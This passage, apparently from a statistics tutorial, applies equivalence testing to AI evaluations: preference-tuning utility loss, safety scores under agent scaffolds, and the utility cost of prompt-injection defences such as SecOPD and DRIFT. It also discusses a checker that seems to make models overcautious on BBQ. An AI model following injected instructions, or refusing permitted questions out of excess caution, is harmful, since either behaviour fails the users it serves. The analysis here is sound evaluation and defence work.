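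The retrospective calculation by Knopov and Shvai avoids this circularity because it takes only the amount of noise from the data and assumes a true difference of zero, the most favourable case for an equivalence test. Even then, the design had only a 3% chance of showing equivalence, which is useful to know when planning the next study. That figure does not help a reader decide whether the two methods are equivalent, but the interval from −3.2 to +4.3 points already shows that the data leave the question open.

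### What to report and what to do next

After the 100-task study, the team could write: "Utility fell by 2 points (90% interval −7.2 to +3.2). This is inconclusive, because we cannot rule out a loss of 5 points, the margin we set in advance. If the filter truly lowers utility by 2 points, we would need about 750 tasks for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 5." The team should also report that 6 tasks were lost and 4 gained, so that others can plan their own studies.

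The team should next run a larger study, with its size calculated in advance. It should analyse the new tasks separately unless it planned from the start to combine them, because adding tasks until the filter passes raises the risk of a false claim. The team may also be able to reduce noise. If many results change because a tool fails at random, repairing the tool will lower q and make every task more informative.

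If the estimate is near or beyond the margin, as it was for the planning agent, the team will probably learn more from reading the lost tasks than from running hundreds of new ones. Reading six lost tasks takes an afternoon and might show that the filter blocks a harmless action that many tasks need. The team could then correct the filter and test the new version on fresh tasks.

The team may have to decide whether to install the filter before it can finish a larger study, and an inconclusive result does not settle that decision. If the filter prevents serious harm, the team could reasonably accept the risk of a 7-point loss and install it for a small group of users first. If the harm is minor, the team could wait for the larger study. In either case, it should tell users that the filter may reduce the agent's usefulness by more than the margin.

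## What published studies found when they tested for equivalence

Two studies from 2026 set their margins in advance and ran equivalence tests on AI systems. One tested whether a round of training reduces the useful work a model does, and the other tested whether the software around a model changes how safe it appears. In both, some comparisons passed while others fell far outside the margin, and the averages hid much of this variation.

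### Three tasks and three verdicts

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Ye Yuan tested what preference tuning does to a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, that works with company filings. The training set had 549 pairs of answers. In 378 of them the better answer was a long analysis, and the worse one was a shorter version without its numbers and dates. In the other 171, the better answer called the right software tool and the worse one called a wrong tool. Yuan repeated the training with eight seeds and tested each resulting model on three tasks of 160 items:

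- Extraction: read a passage and return the company's stock symbol, the section of the filing and the filing date.
- Tool calls: write a command that calls the right tool with the right details.
- Routing: sort a query into one of five categories by giving its exact label.

The margin, which Yuan describes as a researcher's judgement, was 5 points, or 8 of the 160 items. A task passed if the 90% intervals across seeds and across items both lay inside the margin and at least seven of the eight models were within 5 points of the original.

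| Task | Before | After | Difference (points) | Interval over seeds | Interval over items | Models within 5 points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 | Equivalent |
| Tool calls | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 | Equivalence not shown |
| Routing | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 | Not equivalent |

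The extraction result is well supported for filings of this kind. Each interval alone is too narrow to support a claim about the training method on new items, but adding their variances still gives an interval of only about −2.5 to +1.5 points.

Tool calls would have passed the equivalence test if Yuan had accounted only for variation between seeds. The eight models made 45 new errors in total, but these fell on 17 of the 160 items, and five items accounted for 28 of them. Because the models tended to make errors on the same items, the interval over seeds was too narrow, as with the copies of BERT.

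Both intervals for tool calls exclude zero, so accuracy fell, but it is unclear whether it fell by as much as 5 points. The loss is also more serious than 3.5 points suggests, because the failure rate nearly quadrupled, from 1.25% of items for the original model to 4.8% for the tuned models. In 35 of the 45 new errors, the model called the right tool but gave the wrong stock symbol, and a user might not notice that the answer was about the wrong company. A 5-point margin was generous for a baseline this high, since it would have allowed five times as many failures.

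Routing failed under every criterion. The loss ranged from 16.9 to 45.0 points depending on the seed, so a single training run could have produced either figure. Routing was even worse partway through training, when average accuracy was 58.7% and about 20% of the answers were not valid labels, many of them made up, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". By the end, invalid labels had fallen to about 11%, but the share of queries the models put in the wrong category kept rising, from 15% early in training to 26%.

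The average loss over the three tasks would have been 11.4 points, which is not representative of the loss on any one task. Averaging over more tasks could have hidden the routing failure. If routing had been one of ten tasks and the other nine had not changed, the average loss would have been 3 points, inside the margin.

### A collapse that came from the scoring program

During a pilot run, extraction accuracy seemed to drop to 55.0% partway through training. The scoring program required an exact match, and the model had started to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Of the 72 answers marked wrong, 69 differed from the key only in this way. Yuan changed the program to accept both forms, and the same answers then scored 98.1%.

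The change made it easier to show that training had not reduced task performance, so its timing matters. Yuan set the new rule before the main run and did not change it afterwards. At the end of training, about 9% of extraction answers still had the shorter form. Under exact matching, the final score would have been about 88%, and the only task that passed would probably have failed.

The drop was either a scoring fault or a real loss, depending on how the output is used. A person will understand "1", but a program that searches for a section named "Item 1" will find nothing. A team should therefore choose its scoring rule, like its margin, to suit the people or programs that will use the output.

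*Safety Under Scaffolding* describes a similar fault. A scoring program looked for a single capital letter as the model's choice, so when a reply began with "I can determine that", it recorded the answer as option I. The error produced a 48-point gap between two commercial agent frameworks on a test of factual recall. David Gringras, who ran the study, found the fault by reading the raw replies, and correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points. No statistical test would have caught either fault, because both produced large and consistent differences.

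### How far the tuning result reaches

Yuan saw results for two of the eight seeds before freezing the plan. Training was exactly repeatable, so running those seeds again added no independent evidence. The results change little without those two seeds. Extraction is still equivalent, with a loss of 0.2 points, and the item interval for tool calls still extends past the margin, to −5.4. Routing loses 32.5 points.

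The plan's files are dated June 2026, but those dates come from Yuan's own computer, and the files became public only in October, so outsiders have to trust that the plan came first. The plan's main prediction, that all three tasks would be preserved, failed, so the margin was at least not obviously chosen to fit the results.

The plan also did not specify whether a loss of exactly 5 points counted as inside the margin, and one model lost exactly 5.0 points on tool calls. Yuan counted it as inside, which put seven of eight models inside the margin. Counting it as outside would have left six, and tool calls would have failed that condition too. The verdict was the same either way because the item interval had already crossed the margin.

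Preference tuning is a common way to train models to behave safely, but these pairs taught style and tool choice, and none of the tasks involved safety or refusals. That is the bigger limit for a safety team. Yuan also tested only one small model and trained only 0.034% of its parameters. The extraction result may overstate the model's performance, because at least 81 of the 160 items concerned the same company and section as a filing used for the training pairs, an overlap that routing did not have.

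### Measured safety through three scaffolds

Gringras tested for equivalence in safety scores instead of utility. *Safety Under Scaffolding* compares three software wrappers, or scaffolds, with asking the model directly. The first is ReAct. In the second, multi-agent, another copy of the model checks the answer for unsafe, biased or false statements, and the first copy may then revise it once. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into smaller ones, has the model answer each separately and combines the results.

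Six models answered 2,617 items from four benchmarks, both directly and through each scaffold, which gave 62,808 responses. Gringras excluded 2,696 responses, mainly because the wrong version of Google's Gemini had produced 2,000 of them, and analysed the other 60,112. The benchmarks cover social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), agreeing with users' opinions to please them (sycophancy), and refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench, combined).

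Gringras gives two reasons for the 2-point margin. It is the smallest difference that seemed likely to affect a decision about deploying a model, and it is smaller than the gap between models on any of the benchmarks. The first is the right kind of reason, although the study does not describe a particular decision that 2 points would change.

| Condition | Safe responses | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Verdict |
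|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.19 to −0.30 | Equivalent |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.37 to −0.28 | Equivalent |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 (95%) | Safety score falls by more than 2 points |

Like ReAct, multi-agent showed a statistically significant difference from direct responses (p = 0.017 after Holm's correction) but was still equivalent to them within 2 points. Neither scaffold would have passed with a 1-point margin. If Gringras had treated the scaffolded and direct responses as unrelated groups instead of pairing them, neither difference would have been significant, because both 95% intervals would have included zero. Both scaffolds would still have passed the equivalence test, because their 90% intervals would have stayed inside the 2-point margin.

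### What the pooled results hid

The next table gives the same comparisons for each benchmark. Each cell shows the difference in points and its 90% interval.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3), equivalent | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 (−1.1 to +1.7), equivalent | +2.1 (+0.9 to +3.3) | +0.2 (−1.5 to +2.1) |
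| TruthfulQA | +0.6 (−0.1 to +1.3), equivalent | +4.1 (+3.2 to +5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | −0.5 (−1.2 to +0.3), equivalent | +6.7 (+5.0 to +8.4) |

Four of the 12 comparisons are equivalent. Two are inconclusive, both on sycophancy, and one of those missed equivalence by less than a tenth of a point. The other six lie entirely beyond the margin; four are losses and two are gains.

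The multi-agent setup is the closest thing in the study to a safety intervention, because a second copy of the model checks each answer for unsafe or biased content. Its pooled difference of −0.8 combines a loss of 7.6 points on one benchmark with a gain of 4.1 on another, so a team that relied on the pooled result would have missed the setup's effect on BBQ.

BBQ contains ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "unknown", and clear questions, whose text gives the answer. With the checker, models chose "unknown" on the ambiguous questions slightly more often (98.6% compared with 96.8% without it). The loss must therefore come from the clear questions, where accuracy would have had to fall by roughly 17 points if each kind makes up half the benchmark. The checker probably made the models too cautious rather than more biased, but a benchmark that counts both kinds of error as "unsafe"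 cannot distinguish them.

Gringras writes that only map-reduce has a practically significant negative effect on safety. This holds for the pooled results, but under the study's margin, ReAct also has such an effect on XSTest and OR-Bench, and multi-agent has one on BBQ. The table better supports Gringras's broader recommendation to test every configuration separately.

Averaging over models can hide large differences, just as averaging over benchmarks can. Map-reduce made almost no difference to sycophancy on average across six models. But on the same questions, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. Including a few more models like either one could have moved the average well outside the margin. Companies usually deploy a single model, and an equivalence result for six models together gives little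 assurance about any one of them.

The benchmark's format also moved scores by more than the margin. In a separate experiment, Gringras compared matched multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Scores were higher on the open-ended versions, by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. Part of the difference comes from scoring, since a program read the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open-ended ones. The format effect also helps explain the map-reduce result, because that scaffold usually removed the answer options when it split up a question, and so may have changed the test as well as the model's behaviour.

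The study's plan is easier to verify than Yuan's because Gringras registered it with the Open Science Framework, a public registry. Gringras also lists the departures from the plan. The original sycophancy questions turned out to test factual knowledge, so Gringras replaced them in an addendum. Gringras later added a sixth model and changed the main regression. There is a conflict of interest because Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Without that model, map-reduce still lowers the pooled score by 5.6 points.

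### Defences that report utility as a percentage

Defences against prompt injection are safety interventions in the strict sense, and it usually matters how much they reduce task utility. Two papers from 2026 report this reduction in percentages without a measure of their precision.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences on five models and measured utility as how often each agent completed its tasks when not under attack. PIGuard and ProtectAI, two filters that remove text resembling an injected instruction, cut utility by a quarter to a half on every model. DRIFT, which restricts an agent's tool calls to a plan based on the user's request, lowered utility on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2% to 45.6%.

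Those two percentages match 40 and 26 successes in 57 tasks, the smallest number of tasks that fits them both. With 57 tasks, the 90% interval for the change in success rate runs from about −39 to −10 points, even without pairing. That is precise enough to conclude that DRIFT lowers this agent's success rate by far more than 5 points.

The smaller losses are harder to judge. Progent, which limits what an agent's tools may do, reduced utility by up to 7 points. On 57 tasks, that would be a net loss of four. The most precise result possible would be if the agent lost exactly four tasks and gained none. Tango's interval, the method suited to a small number of changes, would then run from −14.7 to −2.2 points. That would show that Progent reduced utility, but not whether the loss was less than 5 points or nearly 15.

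Ma and colleagues treat a 7-point loss as modest compared with DRIFT's 25-point loss. The comparison between defences is fair, but a 7-point loss would exceed the margin for the approval filter.

### The same average with and without a defence

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. During training, the model answers a request whose material contains an injected instruction. A frozen copy of the original model sees the same request without the injection and scores every word of the answer. Words that make sense only as a response to the injection get low scores, and the model learns to avoid them.

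The safety gain is clear. The strongest attack Peng and colleagues tried succeeded on 97.9% of examples against the original model and 9.0% against the trained one.

They describe the original model's utility as maintained "to within a few percentage points". The average over seven benchmarks was 88.1% both before and after training, but as in the scaffold study, some individual scores rose and others fell.

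| Benchmark | Before | After | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (agent tasks with tools) | 92.8% | 90.7% | −2.1 |
| AlpacaEval2 (following instructions) | 81.4% | 80.1% | −1.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97.7% | 97.4% | −0.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.0 |
| SEP (following instructions) | 88.0% | 88.6% | +0.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 79.8% | 81.3% | +1.5 |
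| Minerva-Math (harder mathematics) | 92.7% | 94.3% | +1.6 |

The largest loss is on AgentDojo, the only one of the seven benchmarks in which an agent carries out tasks with tools. People who deploy agents need this defence most, and a better mathematics score does not make up for failed tasks.

The utility table gives no confidence intervals, but the published percentages allow a rough calculation. If the agent attempted each AgentDojo task once, the smallest number of tasks that fits the figures is 97, with 90 solved before training and 88 after. The paper does not report how many tasks went from failed to solved, or from solved to failed. On these counts, though, the original model failed only seven tasks, so at most seven can have gone from failed to solved, which limits the width of the interval. The next table applies Tango's method to the defence and to two alternatives in the same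 paper, Meta-SecAlign and GRPO, which also train the model to resist injections.

| Defence | Tasks solved (of 97) | Difference (points) | Narrowest possible 90% interval | Widest possible 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 90 | 0.0 | −2.7 to +2.7 | −6.7 to +6.7 |
| SecOPD | 88 | −2.1 | −6.0 to +0.7 | −9.3 to +5.0 |
| GRPO | 80 | −10.3 | −16.5 to −6.3 | −18.8 to −2.1 |

SecOPD could not have passed a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin on these tasks, no matter which results changed. The loss may be negligible, but 97 tasks are too few to show that. If the true loss were 2 points and 5% of tasks changed result, a study would need about 340 tasks for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point loss.

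Meta-SecAlign solved as many tasks as the original model, but whether it passes the equivalence test depends on unpublished per-task results. It passes comfortably if both models solved the same 90 tasks, and fails if it lost seven of those tasks and gained seven others. GRPO clearly reduces utility, though only the narrower interval shows that the loss exceeds 5 points.

Peng and colleagues call SecOPD's 0.8-point advantage over Meta-SecAlign an improvement in robustness but describe utility as broadly preserved after a 2.1-point loss. Axelsson warns against this kind of double standard. The advantage comes from AgentDojo, where injections succeeded in 5.5% of 949 cases against Meta-SecAlign and 4.7% against SecOPD, a difference of seven attacks. Treating the two defences as separate groups gives a 95% interval of about −2.7 to +1.2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.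 A 0.8-point reduction in successful attacks could still be worth having, because a successful attack may do much more harm than a failed task.

The paper's most useful evidence about utility comes from Peng and colleagues' reading of individual answers to 46 Minerva-Math problems that the original model solved and the trained model was marked wrong on. Only four of the trained model's answers failed because of bad mathematics. In 20 cases the model switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer, and in ten it stopped before finishing. The other 12 answers were correct, but the scoring program had marked them wrong.

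The overall score on this benchmark still rose by 1.6 points, so the trained model must have solved more than 46 problems that the original had failed. It would probably have passed a non-inferiority test on the score, but that test would not have shown that it sometimes answers a question nobody asked. This error could do far more damage in an agent that sends emails or makes payments than in a mathematics test.
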